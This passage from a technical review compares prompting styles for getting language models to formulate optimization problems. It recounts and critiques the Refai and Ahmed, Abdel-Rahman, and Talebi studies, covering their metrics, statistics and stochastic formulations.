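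Xiao and colleagues tested the roles by giving every expert the same "helpful assistant" instruction and removing the reference material. Accuracy fell by 7.1 points on ComplexOR and 3.8 on LPWP. Removing only the reference material lowered accuracy by 2.6 and 0.9 points, so the roles probably account for more than half of the loss, though the remaining 4.5 points on ComplexOR amount to fewer than two problems. The experiment tests roles within a team, not whether a persona helps a single prompt.

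Another version of Chain-of-Experts chose the experts at random instead of using the conductor, with the same number of forward steps. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points on each benchmark. The random version still solved 21.1% of the ComplexOR problems, compared with 0.5% for the standard prompt, so most of the system's advantage must come from something other than the conductor's choices, such as the additional calls, the experts' prompts or the chance to retry.

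The COOPA test shows more directly what extra attempts add, because both versions use the same stages. The extra attempts added 3.0 points, which is nearly all of COOPA's lead over OR-LLM-Agent. The gain was largest for the weakest model, Qwen3-30B, at 8.9 points, while GPT-5.2 lost 0.1. Replacing the first formulation with a later one corrected 181 answers and spoiled 95. Li and colleagues credit the scoring, but the later formulations might be better simply because they are revisions. Testing a version that always used the third attempt would distinguish between the two explanations.

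Feedback from running the code has the most consistent support. It also helped outside the Qwen family, raising gpt-oss-20b from 39.3% to 67.4% in the tests by Luo and colleagues. *OptSkills* reports a similar result for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose average accuracy on five benchmarks was 43.2% when it wrote code directly and 56.2% when it could call tools to run the code. The four multi-step workflows in the same study, including Chain-of-Experts and OptiMUS, averaged between 34% and 42%.

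A program that omits a truck limit can still run without an error, so a test that only runs the program gives the model nothing to correct. That may be why OptiCycle's execution feedback didn't help Qwen3-8B on Mamo Complex LP, where accuracy went from 37.6% to 36.7%. A stage that lists the rules in the problem text could find the missing limit, so staging and execution feedback address different errors.

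A fair test of staging would give both versions the same token budget and the same chance to run and revise their code. In one version, the model would work on the whole formulation throughout, and in the other it would complete the variables, objective and constraints separately. Luo and colleagues list a comparison with matched budgets as future work. Constraint recall would be a useful measure, because a separate constraint stage is expected to help the model find more of the rules.

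## Six prompts on four problems: the 2025 comparison by Refai and Ahmed

In October 2025, Refai and Ahmed tested six prompts on the same three models and four problems, without the extra components of systems such as Chain-of-Experts. They published scores for every part of every formulation, so we can check their conclusions against the scores.

The four problems come from ComplexOR. Two of them, knapsack and aircraft landing, came up in the section on program-of-thought prompting. The aircraft assignment problem is to assign aircraft to routes at the lowest cost while carrying all the passengers, and the diet problem is to find the cheapest foods that meet nutritional requirements. The researchers rate knapsack easy, aircraft assignment and diet medium, and aircraft landing hard.

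The models were GPT-5, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and DeepSeek-Math 7B Instruct, a small model fine-tuned for mathematics. The tables give one result for each of the 72 combinations of six prompts, three models and four problems.

Judging by the token counts, the models probably received only the description of each problem, without its data. Someone then had to turn each formulation into a Gurobi program and add the numbers, and that step can remove flaws. On the diet problem, DeepSeek's formulation under the modular prompt had none of the right variables, but its optimality gap was 0. A solver can't find the cheapest diet without variables for the foods, so either the marking was too strict or the formulation was repaired during conversion.

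### Six short prompts

| Prompt | Instruction, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Basic | Identify the variables, objective and constraints, then write the formulation |
| Expert persona | As an optimization expert, define the variables, formulate the objective and list the constraints |
| Chain-of-thought | Think step by step: identify the objective, define the variables, write the objective function and list the constraints |
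| Program-of-thought | Use logic-based reasoning to define the variables, specify the objective, add the constraints and identify the type of model |
| Self-consistency | Write three formulations independently, compare them internally and output the best |
| Modular | Write only the variables, then only the objective, then only the constraints, then combine them |

The first five prompts are very similar. All name the three parts of a formulation and tell the model to output it without explanation. On the knapsack problem, the basic prompt and the description together take 137 tokens. The program-of-thought version adds 5 tokens, self-consistency 9, the persona 12 and chain-of-thought 21.

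Three of the prompts differ substantially from the methods they are named after. The chain-of-thought prompt forbids explanations, the program-of-thought prompt doesn't ask for code, and the self-consistency prompt lets the model pick a draft without counting votes. We therefore can't use their results to judge how effective written reasoning, executed code or voting is.

The modular prompt is closer to the technique it is named after. The paper prints it as one list of four steps, about 40 words longer than the basic prompt, but it used between 234 and 760 more input tokens than the basic prompt. The researchers may therefore have sent the steps separately and repeated the problem description. That explanation doesn't fit the counts well either, because later prompts would then normally include the model's earlier answers. Those answers differed in length, yet the input counts are the same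 for all three models.

Other researchers define the styles differently. *ReLoop* (2026) calls its four-stage prompt (understand, formalize, synthesize, verify) chain-of-thought, but under the labels used here it would be closer to modular prompting. It reports that the prompt prevents many formulation errors.

Refai and Ahmed also revised their prompts during the study until the formulations were as accurate and consistent as they could make them. They apparently did this on the same four problems, so the final scores may be higher than they would be on new problems. If some prompts needed more revision than others, that also affects the comparison between them.

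### The reported ranking and a recount

Refai and Ahmed conclude that chain-of-thought, self-consistency and modular prompting work best. They base this on a combined score for each prompt and problem, which they calculated in four steps:

1. Scale each measure so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.
2. Reverse the scale for errors, response times and token counts, so that a higher score is always better.
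3. Average the response time and the two token counts (input and output) into one efficiency score.
4. Average all the scores across measures and models.

The table below is a recount from the published results, not a table from the paper. Each prompt has 12 runs, one for each model on each problem. The combined score is calculated in the four steps, with each problem scaled separately and blank cells left out.

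| Prompt | Runs with zero gap | Mean constraint recall | Mean variable recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 88% |
| Expert persona | 9 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 83% |
| Chain-of-thought | 8 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 81% |
| Program-of-thought | 8 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 82% |
| Self-consistency | 9 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 79% |
| Modular | 9 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 84% |

The recount doesn't support the paper's ranking. The basic prompt has the best combined score and self-consistency the worst, even when the scaling covers all four problems together. Chain-of-thought and program-of-thought tie for the fewest runs with zero gap. The modular prompt is the only one that beats the basic prompt on any of these measures, and it does so only on constraint recall.

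Some of the paper's explanations also conflict with its tables. On the landing problem, Refai and Ahmed describe chain-of-thought as strong, particularly for GPT-5. But GPT-5 had the same accuracy scores with chain-of-thought as with the basic prompt, and the other two models found only half of the constraints. On aircraft assignment, they name self-consistency first among the most reliable prompts, although it produced the largest gap in the study.

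The combined score is also a poor way to compare prompts. Scaling between the lowest and highest values lets one extreme result hide the differences among the others. On aircraft assignment, the largest gap was 160, so a gap of 0.45 (45%) scores 0.997 out of 1. On the knapsack problem, every formulation was complete and gave the right optimum, but the prompts' scores differed because of brevity, speed and harmless extra constraints.

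### Five results behind the differences in gap

Most of the 72 runs don't help rank the prompts by optimality gap. GPT-5 had zero gap in all 24 of its runs, and Llama and DeepSeek had zero gap on every knapsack and diet run. Each prompt therefore had zero gap in at least eight of its 12 runs, and the prompts can differ only in the other four, which are Llama's and DeepSeek's runs on the two aircraft problems.

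Only five of these 24 remaining runs had zero gap. Two used the basic prompt, and one each used the persona, self-consistency and modular prompts. The basic prompt's lead of two over chain-of-thought could easily be chance. If two of the eight runs with these two prompts succeed and the prompt makes no difference, the probability that both successes fall under the basic prompt is 4/8 × 3/7, or 21%.

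The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of prompt. GPT-5 had zero gap in all 24 of its runs, DeepSeek in 16 of 24 and Llama in 13 of 24. Across prompts, the share of runs with zero gap ranged only from 67% to 83%.

The knapsack and diet problems may have been too familiar to reveal differences between the prompts. Both are standard textbook examples, so a model could reproduce the usual formulation whatever the prompt asked. Chen and colleagues, who built the OPT-Engine generator, warn that fixed benchmark problems are probably in the models' training data.

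### Does constraint error predict the gap?

Refai and Ahmed also looked for measures that predict the optimality gap. They report that constraint RMSE, the numerical error in the constraints, is the most reliable, with a correlation of r = 0.92. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gap rises linearly with the error, without scatter, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

The recount gives the same correlation, 0.92, over the 69 runs for which the tables report a gap. But nearly all of it comes from Llama's run on aircraft assignment with the self-consistency prompt, which has a gap of 160 and a constraint error of 37.63. No other gap in the study is above 1. Without that run, the correlation falls to about 0.18.

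One distant point can have this effect because a correlation depends on how far each result lies from the average. The other 68 runs form a cluster near zero, and the best-fit line runs from that cluster to the outlier.

The outlier may be a mistake. The optimum for aircraft assignment is 700, so a gap of 160 means the formulation's objective value was wrong by 112,000, on a problem where assigning one aircraft costs a few hundred. Someone could have entered a percentage in a column of fractions. If the true gap was 1.6, the correlation over all 69 runs is about 0.52.

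A second unusual run, the DeepSeek diet formulation with none of the right variables, has the opposite effect because it has a constraint error of 14 but no gap. Without these two runs, the correlation is about 0.46, but much of that is because the landing problem has both large errors and large gaps. Within the landing problem, the correlation is only about 0.15.

Individual runs show that the link is weak. In 13 runs the constraints had some numerical error but the gap was zero. In seven others the model found every constraint with no numerical error, but the gap was not zero.

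The reported errors also seem inconsistent with the measure's definition, which covers only matched constraints. On the diet problem, Refai and Ahmed attribute errors of 1.42 to missing non-negativity constraints, which the formula should exclude. If missing constraints count towards the error, it will be higher when constraint recall is low. This could partly explain the paper's correlation of −0.51 between error and recall.

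The reported correlation between constraint recall and the gap is weaker (r = −0.39), but excluding the extreme Llama run strengthens it slightly, to about −0.48. The correlation is about −0.31 within the landing problem and almost zero across the other three problems. Looking for missing constraints is sensible advice, but these 72 runs support it only modestly.

### A landing problem with an optimum of zero

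In the landing problem, the true optimum is 0. The formula for the optimality gap divides by the optimum, so the gap is undefined for every plan.

The table still reports gaps between 0.24 and 1.00 for ten of the landing runs, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated them. These are ten of the study's 16 non-zero gaps. A reported gap of zero can mean that the formulation reached an objective value of 0, so the recount remains usable. The sizes of the landing gaps, and any correlation that includes them, are much less certain.

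Reaching 0 is also an easy test because landing on target already satisfies the separation rules, so a formulation without them has the same optimum. With four of the six prompts, GPT-5 found only three-quarters of the landing constraints but still had zero gap every time. The paper attributes the lower recall to separation rules that GPT-5 enforced only partially.

Changing one number would make the test much harder. The target times are 4, 8 and 14, and the second and third aircraft must land at least 4 apart. If the second aircraft's target were 12 instead of 8, the optimal solution would land it at 10, two units early, for a penalty of 20 (10 per unit). A formulation without the separation rules would still return 0. With a true optimum of 20, the gap formula would work and give a gap of 1.

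Two of DeepSeek's landing results are hard to reconcile with any method of calculation. With both the program-of-thought and modular prompts, its constraint precision and recall were 1 and its errors in the constraints and the objective were 0. The same objective and constraints should give the same optimum, but the reported gaps are 0.92 and 0.75. In both formulations, DeepSeek found only one of the four kinds of variable. Perhaps the constraints used variables that it had not defined, and the program then failed to enforce those constraints properly.

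### What counts as a missing constraint

The landing results also raise doubts about how the researchers counted constraints. The denominator of recall is the number of constraints in the reference, which should be the same in every run on one problem. The landing table contains recalls of 0.50, 0.66, 0.75 and 1.00. A recall of 0.66 (two-thirds) is possible only if the number of reference constraints is divisible by 3, and 0.75 only if it is divisible by 4. The number would therefore have to be at least 12, but the reference formulation has only five lines of constraints. The marker probably grouped the constraints differently from run to run.

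The reference for aircraft assignment is open to question. It uses yes-or-no variables, so at most one aircraft of each type can fly a route. The description has no such rule and only limits the firm to the aircraft it has, which are two of the first type, three of the second and one of the third. With two routes, yes-or-no variables allow each type to be used at most twice, so the limits on the first two types never matter.

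On this problem, lower recall doesn't always mean a worse formulation. A formulation that allows any whole number of aircraft on a route fits the description at least as well as one with a yes-or-no restriction, but the marking counts the restriction as a missing constraint. Refai and Ahmed attribute DeepSeek's recall of 0.66 with the persona and program-of-thought prompts to this omission. DeepSeek's gap with the persona prompt was still zero.

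Even with these problems, the tables show why the gap alone isn't enough to judge a formulation. Of the 53 runs with zero gap, 12 had incomplete constraint recall. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 found only two of the five diet constraints with the program-of-thought prompt but still reached the right optimum. The paper's summary of that problem wrongly describes GPT-5's recall as perfect throughout, even though this was the clearest failure of any prompt on the strongest model.

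### GPT-5's settings

The paper lists a temperature of 0.1 for all three models, but GPT-5 does not accept that setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* states that requests to `gpt-5` that include a temperature raise an error. In the forum discussion *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tried 0.1 on the smaller GPT-5 nano received a message that only the default value of 1 is supported.

The listed limit of 800 output tokens is also doubtful. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, hidden reasoning counts towards the output limit and can use it up before any visible text. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. With a limit of 800, some of GPT-5's 24 answers would probably have been cut short or empty, especially on the landing problem.

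This may be because the researchers used a different version. A user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists a variant, `gpt-5-chat-latest`, that doesn't reason and accepts a temperature. But the paper names the model as `gpt-5`, and on the landing problem the model once took 56 seconds to produce 98 tokens, which looks more like hidden reasoning.

It is also possible that they used the ChatGPT website, where neither setting is available. Nearly all of GPT-5's response times are whole seconds, while the other two models' times have two decimal places, so someone may have timed GPT-5 by hand. DeepSeek's and Llama's times on the diet problem are identical to the hundredth of a second with all six prompts, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

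The study tried each prompt only once on each problem, and GPT-5's answers could vary noticeably between attempts if it ran at its default temperature. *Debugging LLM Failures Systematically* (tianpan.co, 2026) cites studies in which accuracy varied by up to 15% even at a temperature of 0, because servers process requests in changing groups and round numbers differently. GPT-5's 24 zero gaps are too consistent to be luck, but a difference between two prompts on a single problem could easily disappear in a second attempt.

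Hidden reasoning would also explain why the prompts had so little effect on GPT-5. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises against telling reasoning models to think step by step, since they already do so internally. On each of the four problems, GPT-5's accuracy scores were the same with the basic, persona and chain-of-thought prompts. With the other three prompts, its scores changed only on the landing and diet problems, apart from a constraint error of 0.06 on aircraft assignment.

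### Modular prompting and the missing constraints

The modular prompt's high constraint recall is the most credible difference between the prompts. That difference comes from the landing problem, where only the modular prompt led all three models to find every constraint.

| Prompt | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Expert persona | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
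| Chain-of-thought | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Program-of-thought | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-consistency | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Modular | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The inconsistent counting affects this result less than the others, because a recall of 1 means no constraint is missing, however the marker groups them. The result also fits the purpose of a separate step for constraints.

But the program-of-thought prompt, which has no separate steps, also gave DeepSeek and Llama full recall. This makes it harder to attribute full recall to the staging, and with one run per model, some of the pattern may be chance. On the other three problems, average recall was 1.00 with the basic prompt and 0.98 with the modular prompt.

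Finding every constraint also didn't help the smaller models solve the landing problem. With the modular prompt, DeepSeek had a reported gap of 0.75, and Llama's gap is blank in the table. Each found only one of the four kinds of variable, which is a risk when the prompt has the model settle on its variables in the first step. GPT-5 found all four kinds with the modular prompt and three with every other prompt.

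On aircraft assignment, DeepSeek found all the reference constraints with the modular prompt, but half of the constraints it wrote were not in the reference. Its variables and objective function were correct and its gap was 0.45, so the extra constraints probably ruled out the best plan. The paper treats constraint precision as secondary to recall, but here the extra constraints seem to have hurt the result as much as missing ones would.

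The modular prompt used about three times as many input tokens as the basic prompt (an average of 586 against 198) but about half as many output tokens (146 against 278). Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so the modular prompt can cost less overall. At the prices listed in OpenAI's *GPT-5*, $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, GPT-5's average answer would cost about 0.11 cents with the modular prompt and 0.19 cents with the basic one.

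The true costs are probably higher. GPT-5's recorded output for the knapsack problem under the modular prompt is 20 tokens, which is hardly enough for the final formulation, let alone the three steps before it. Hidden reasoning would add more, since OpenAI charges for it as output. A thousand hidden tokens cost one cent, several times as much as either visible answer, so the amount of reasoning would affect the bill far more than prompt length.

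## Comparisons on network and stochastic problems

Refai and Ahmed took their four problems from one benchmark, and two are textbook standards. Two other studies, both from August 2025, compared prompts on less familiar problems. One covers computer networks, and the other covers decisions under uncertainty, which need kinds of constraints that an ordinary linear program doesn't have.

### Ten network problems

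In *Teaching LLMs to Think Mathematically*, Abdel-Rahman, Alslman and colleagues (2025) wrote ten problems about routing, resource allocation and scheduling in networks. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Math 7B, a small model that also appears in the six-way comparison. Refai is an author of both studies, and their expert-persona, chain-of-thought and self-consistency prompts are very similar.

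The prompts again forbid explanations and involve no vote, so the study doesn't test written reasoning or sampled self-consistency. It also has no basic prompt, so its results can rank the three styles but can't show whether any of them works better than a direct request.

The researchers ran every prompt with zero, one and two solved examples. The three numbers in each cell of the table show, in that order, how many of the ten problems had an optimality gap of zero.

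| Prompt | GPT-4o, zero gap | DeepSeek-Math, zero gap | GPT-4o, compilation rate | DeepSeek-Math, compilation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert persona | 6, 6, 6 | 4, 6, 5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Chain-of-thought | 6, 6, 6 | 5, 3, 6 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Self-consistency | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

For GPT-4o, the three prompts produced the same gap in 29 of the 30 combinations of problem and number of examples. The exception is the third problem without examples, where the gap was 0.75 with chain-of-thought and 0.25 with the other two. GPT-4o's formulations differed between prompts, since their overlap with the reference varied slightly, but they led to the same optimum.

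DeepSeek-Math's results depend more on the prompt, but not consistently. Chain-of-thought did best without examples, worst with one example and best again with two. With ten problems and one run each, differences of one or two problems mean little.

The compilation rates are more consistent, because the prompting styles rank in the same order for both models, with the persona first and self-consistency last. Abdel-Rahman and colleagues conclude that the persona often performs well, especially for GPT-4o. For that model, only the compilation rate supports their conclusion, since the persona's gaps are no better than those with self-consistency.

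Even the compilation rates are hard to interpret. Each prompt should have led to 30 programs per model, but rates of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 are impossible with 30 programs. They are possible with 20. If there were 20, three of GPT-4o's programs failed to compile with self-consistency and none failed with the persona. If three failures were spread at random over those 40 programs, all three would fall under self-consistency about 12% of the time.

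The prompts also call for mathematical formulations, not code, and the paper's account of the experiment doesn't explain how the formulations became programs. Nor does it explain how the tables can list an optimality gap for every run when some programs failed to compile. Someone may have repaired the code, or entered a fixed value such as 1 for failures.

Some gaps of 1 must come from wrong objective values rather than failed programs. With the persona prompt, all of GPT-4o's programs compiled, yet its gap on the ninth problem was 1 in all three runs. A gap of 1 calculated from an objective value means that the value was either zero or twice the optimum. For example, reversing the box inequality in the van-and-truck problem brings the cost down to 0, which gives a gap of 1.

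### What solved examples changed

GPT-4o had zero gap on six problems in every setting, but not always the same six. With one example, its gap on the fifth problem fell from 0.13 to zero, but its gap rose from zero to 0.04 on the first problem and from 0.18 to 2.5 on the seventh. A second example changed none of the gaps.

If the objective is a cost, a gap of 2.5 means the model's answer is 3.5 times the true minimum, or 1,960 instead of 560 in our example. With the persona prompt, the seventh problem alone raised GPT-4o's average gap over the ten problems from 0.16 to 0.38. This problem is also the clearest exception to GPT-4o's lead over DeepSeek-Math. With examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-Math, the smaller model, had the lower gap in five of six runs.

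The examples came from ComplexOR, not from networking. They could show GPT-4o a suitable notation but also suggest a structure that doesn't fit. If a solved example required a firm to use its whole fleet, a model might copy that requirement and write t = 2 in the van-and-truck formulation. The tests of worked examples on school mathematics showed the same trade-off between guidance and distraction. Distraction is only a possible explanation here, because the study includes no analysis of what went wrong in the seventh problem.

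DeepSeek-Math gained a little from examples. Across the three prompts, it had zero gap in 12 of 30 runs without examples, 13 with one and 16 with two. A weaker model has more to gain from a finished formulation. However, one example lowered DeepSeek-Math's chain-of-thought result from five problems to three.

### Why shared symbols are a poor measure

The third measure in the study is the token-level F1 score. It treats the formulation as a string of tokens and counts how many of them also appear in the reference. It combines precision and recall, calculated here over tokens instead of constraints:

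F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score measures spelling more than meaning. Suppose each number, variable and sign in the box constraint counts as one token:

| Version | Tokens shared with the reference | F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40v + 100t ≥ 260 (reference) | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | yes |
| 260 − 40v ≤ 100t | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | yes |
| 40v + 100t ≤ 260 | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | no |

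The second version requires the trucks to carry whatever the vans leave behind, which is the same rule. It scores lower than the third version, which allows the firm to move no boxes. If the correct version named its variables x and y, it would lose two more matches and its score would fall to 0.43.

The published scores have the same fault. In every setting, GPT-4o had its highest F1 on the ninth problem (0.69 to 0.76), but its gap there was always 1. On the fourth problem, its F1 was only 0.25 to 0.35, but its gap was always zero. A DeepSeek-Math formulation of the ninth problem had the highest F1 in the study, 0.86, with a gap of 1. With a second example in the same prompt, F1 fell to 0.81, but the gap shrank to 0.06.

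F1 also overstates the benefit of solved examples. Adding one example raised GPT-4o's F1 score on all ten problems under all three prompts, including the seventh problem, where the gap grew so much. A model learns the reference's notation from examples, and using that notation raises F1 whether or not the mathematics improves.

Abdel-Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures shows where an error is. A large gap could come from the variables, the constraints or the objective. They recommend scoring each part separately, as the six-way comparison did two months later.

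### Decisions before the facts are known

In all the problems so far, the firm knows how many boxes it must move. Stochastic optimization covers decisions that depend on quantities nobody knows yet. Suppose the firm has to hire its vehicles the day before, when there is a 50% chance of 220 boxes, a 40% chance of 260 and a 10% chance of 300.

The firm could insist on enough room for every case, which takes 1 truck and 5 vans and costs 650. Or it could accept a small risk. A chance constraint requires a rule to hold with at least a given probability:

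P(40v + 100t ≥ D) ≥ 0.9

Here D is the unknown number of boxes. Room for 260 is enough, so 1 truck and 4 vans will do, at 560.

A solver such as Gurobi can't read that probability directly. The usual conversion gives each case s a yes-or-no variable zₛ, which is 1 if the firm gives up on that case:

40v + 100t ≥ Dₛ − M × zₛ for every s

0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.1z₃ ≤ 0.1

M is a big-M constant, at least 300 here, that switches off the capacity rule for an abandoned case. The second line limits the total probability of abandoned cases to 10%.

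When a problem has several uncertain constraints, its wording determines whether they apply individually or jointly. If the firm serves two towns, individual chance constraints might require each town to receive all its boxes with 90% probability. If the failures fall on different days, both towns would be fully served on only 80% of days. A joint chance constraint requires a 90% probability that both towns are fully served. A language model that confuses the two types writes a valid program with a different guarantee from the one required.

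In a two-stage problem, the firm can react once it knows the number of boxes. Suppose it can call in late vans on the day, at 140 each, and let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the number it calls in each case. The formulation minimizes the cost of hiring plus the expected cost of reacting:

```
minimize     90v + 200t + 0.5·140y₁ + 0.4·140y₂ + 0.1·140y₃
subject to   40v + 100t + 40y₁ ≥ 220
             40v + 100t + 40y₂ ≥ 260
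             40v + 100t + 40y₃ ≥ 300
             t ≤ 2
             all variables whole numbers, 0 or more
```

The best plan is to hire one truck and three vans in advance, then call no late vans if there are 220 boxes, one if there are 260 and two if there are 300. The expected cost is 554. Writing out the cases like this is called the extensive form.

A language model can easily drop the subscripts on y. If it writes a single y for all cases, the number of late vans can't depend on the number of boxes. The firm then has to prepare for 300 boxes every time, late vans become pointless, and the cost goes back up to 650.

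### Five prompts and a score for partial success

Talebi (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models*, tested whether ChatGPT models could formulate stochastic optimization problems as Gurobi programs. The nine test problems, which included electricity planning, vehicle fleets and emergency supplies, each had two versions. Two of the nine have two stages but no uncertainty and served as a baseline. Testing every version with four models (two variants of GPT-3.5, plus GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo) and five prompts took 360 runs.

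| Prompt | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Plain | The role of a Python programmer in operations research, and an instruction to give the code directly |
| Short chain-of-thought | A similar role, and a request to analyse the problem step by step before the code |
| Staged chain-of-thought | Separate steps to extract the data and variables, write the model, and expand it into cases |
| Chain-of-thought with templates | Similar steps, with the general mathematical form of each problem type |
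| Multi-agent | An extractor, a formulator, four reviewers and an updater, each with its own prompt |

Every prompt includes a starter program. Even the plain prompt assigns a role, so the experiment doesn't test personas. The staged versions are close to what this work calls modular prompting.

Talebi expected few programs to be completely right and designed a score that gives partial credit. Software first runs the generated program and checks the optimal value. It then extracts the variables, constraints and objective from the code. It pairs each generated variable with the reference variable it most resembles in type, limits and use. After renaming the variables to match, it compares the constraints and the objective, using algebra software to recognize some rearranged expressions.

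The partial score is the share of the reference's parts that have a match, so it works like recall for the whole formulation. A separate score gives the share of generated parts that have no match, which is 1 minus precision. The van-and-truck formulation has five parts: two variables, two constraints and an objective. A generated version that omitted only the truck limit would score 80%, but it would still pass a check of the optimal value.

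This is a better idea than token-level F1, but variables match too easily. The software ignores only pairs that score zero, and any two variables that each appear somewhere in their programs score at least 1. A program with enough variables will therefore get nearly full marks for them, whatever they represent. A variable's type affects the pairing but not the final score, so the van-and-truck version that allows fractions would get 100% for its structure.

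The software can also miss correct work. It looks for variables created with Gurobi's `addVars` command, so it would find none in the short program shown earlier, which uses `addVar`.

### Not one correct optimum

None of the 360 runs produced the right optimal value, and many programs had syntax errors, incomplete solver commands or invalid variable declarations. The prompts can therefore be compared only on partial credit, which was often low. On problems with individual chance constraints, the average partial score was below 20% for every model. On two-stage problems with uncertainty, no model matched the objective.

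The plain prompt did worst and often produced no complete program. Asking for step-by-step analysis, with little else changed, clearly raised the partial scores. Part of that gain must come from the model producing complete programs more often.

Among the other four prompts, the leader depended on the type of problem:

| Problem type | Best partial score | Best match of objective |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages, uncertain | Multi-agent | None above zero |
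| Two stages, no uncertainty | Short chain-of-thought | Multi-agent |
| Individual chance constraints | Templates | Templates |
| Joint chance constraints | Templates and multi-agent | Short chain-of-thought |

Averaged over all problems, the multi-agent prompt had the highest partial score and the template prompt came second, but this lead may not be reliable. Talebi revised the paper twice in January 2026, and an earlier version of the conclusions describes the two prompts as comparable and singles out templates with GPT-4-Turbo. On the electricity problem, which the study repeated ten times, the multi-agent scores varied by more than 20% in two of the runs, while the short chain-of-thought prompt was among the steadiest.

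On two-stage problems with uncertainty, a weakness of the multi-agent prompt is that it produced more extra parts than any other prompt. The published account of the template prompt is contradictory, saying first that it produced the fewest extra parts overall and then that it produced a relatively high number. The plain prompt produced few extra parts, but only because it produced so little code.

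The design of the multi-agent system may have limited its benefit. Its four reviewers have identical prompts, and Talebi expects random variation to give them different views, but the study used a temperature of 0 throughout, which removes most of that variation. The reviewers also read the code without running it. Feedback from running the program had the most consistent support in the tests of modular systems, and running the code here would have caught many of the errors that kept accuracy at zero.

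One supply-chain problem is to decide which facilities to open before knowing demand, then ship goods at the lowest expected cost. Talebi ran the multi-agent prompt on it 15 times with GPT-4-Turbo and published the program with the highest partial score. That program matched all four reference variables but not the objective or any of the six constraints, so it scored 4 out of 11, or 36%. The paper's table lists 36% as the share of extra parts, but that share is 64% in the scoring log.

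The program failed to compile, and much of the trouble was with subscripts. Each shipping link has two ends, but the code that adds up shipping costs expects three values per link. The rules for flow into and out of a facility also used the wrong subscripts, and Talebi found their logic wrong too. The general form of the expected cost was right. A person could use the program as a list of variables to define, but would have to rewrite most of the rest.

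Language models that fail at this task may still be able to reason about uncertainty. In *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025), Kumar, Peng and colleagues tested models on graduate homework, doctoral exam problems, and decisions made through simulation. They concluded that the models could potentially automate such work at a level comparable with human experts. The models were stronger on these tasks, which didn't require a complete solver program with chance constraints.

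### Where the two comparisons agree

Chain-of-thought is the only style that both studies tested by name, and the results seem to conflict. It clearly beat the plain prompt on stochastic problems. On network problems, it made almost no difference to GPT-4o's gaps, and fewer programs worked with it than with the persona.

Differences between the prompts explain much of the conflict. Talebi's chain-of-thought prompt lets the model write an analysis before the code, while Abdel-Rahman and colleagues ask for steps but ban explanations. The comparisons also use different baselines. One compares chain-of-thought with a request for code that doesn't list the parts of the formulation, and the other compares it with a persona prompt that already names the variables, objective and constraints.

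The choice of measure also affects whether prompts appear to differ. If the stochastic study had reported only the share of correct optimal values, its five prompts would have tied at zero. In the network study, GPT-4o's gaps were identical, but partial credit for each part might have shown differences.

Both studies found that no prompt did best on every problem, and both recommend choosing the prompt to suit the problem. Their findings on adding material to the prompt are also compatible. Solved examples from other fields had mixed effects on network problems, while templates for the right type of problem seemed to help with chance constraints. A template can show the model how to convert a chance constraint, which it may not know how to do and which a solved diet or warehouse problem doesn't show. Neither study directly compared solved examples with templates.

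Newer models have superseded all six models in these tests. GPT-4o had already followed GPT-4-Turbo when the stochastic study came out. The zero accuracy on stochastic problems is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would perform, especially one that can run its own code. The ranking of the prompts may also be out of date, because the plain prompt's main fault was returning incomplete programs, which newer models have largely stopped doing on ordinary optimization problems.
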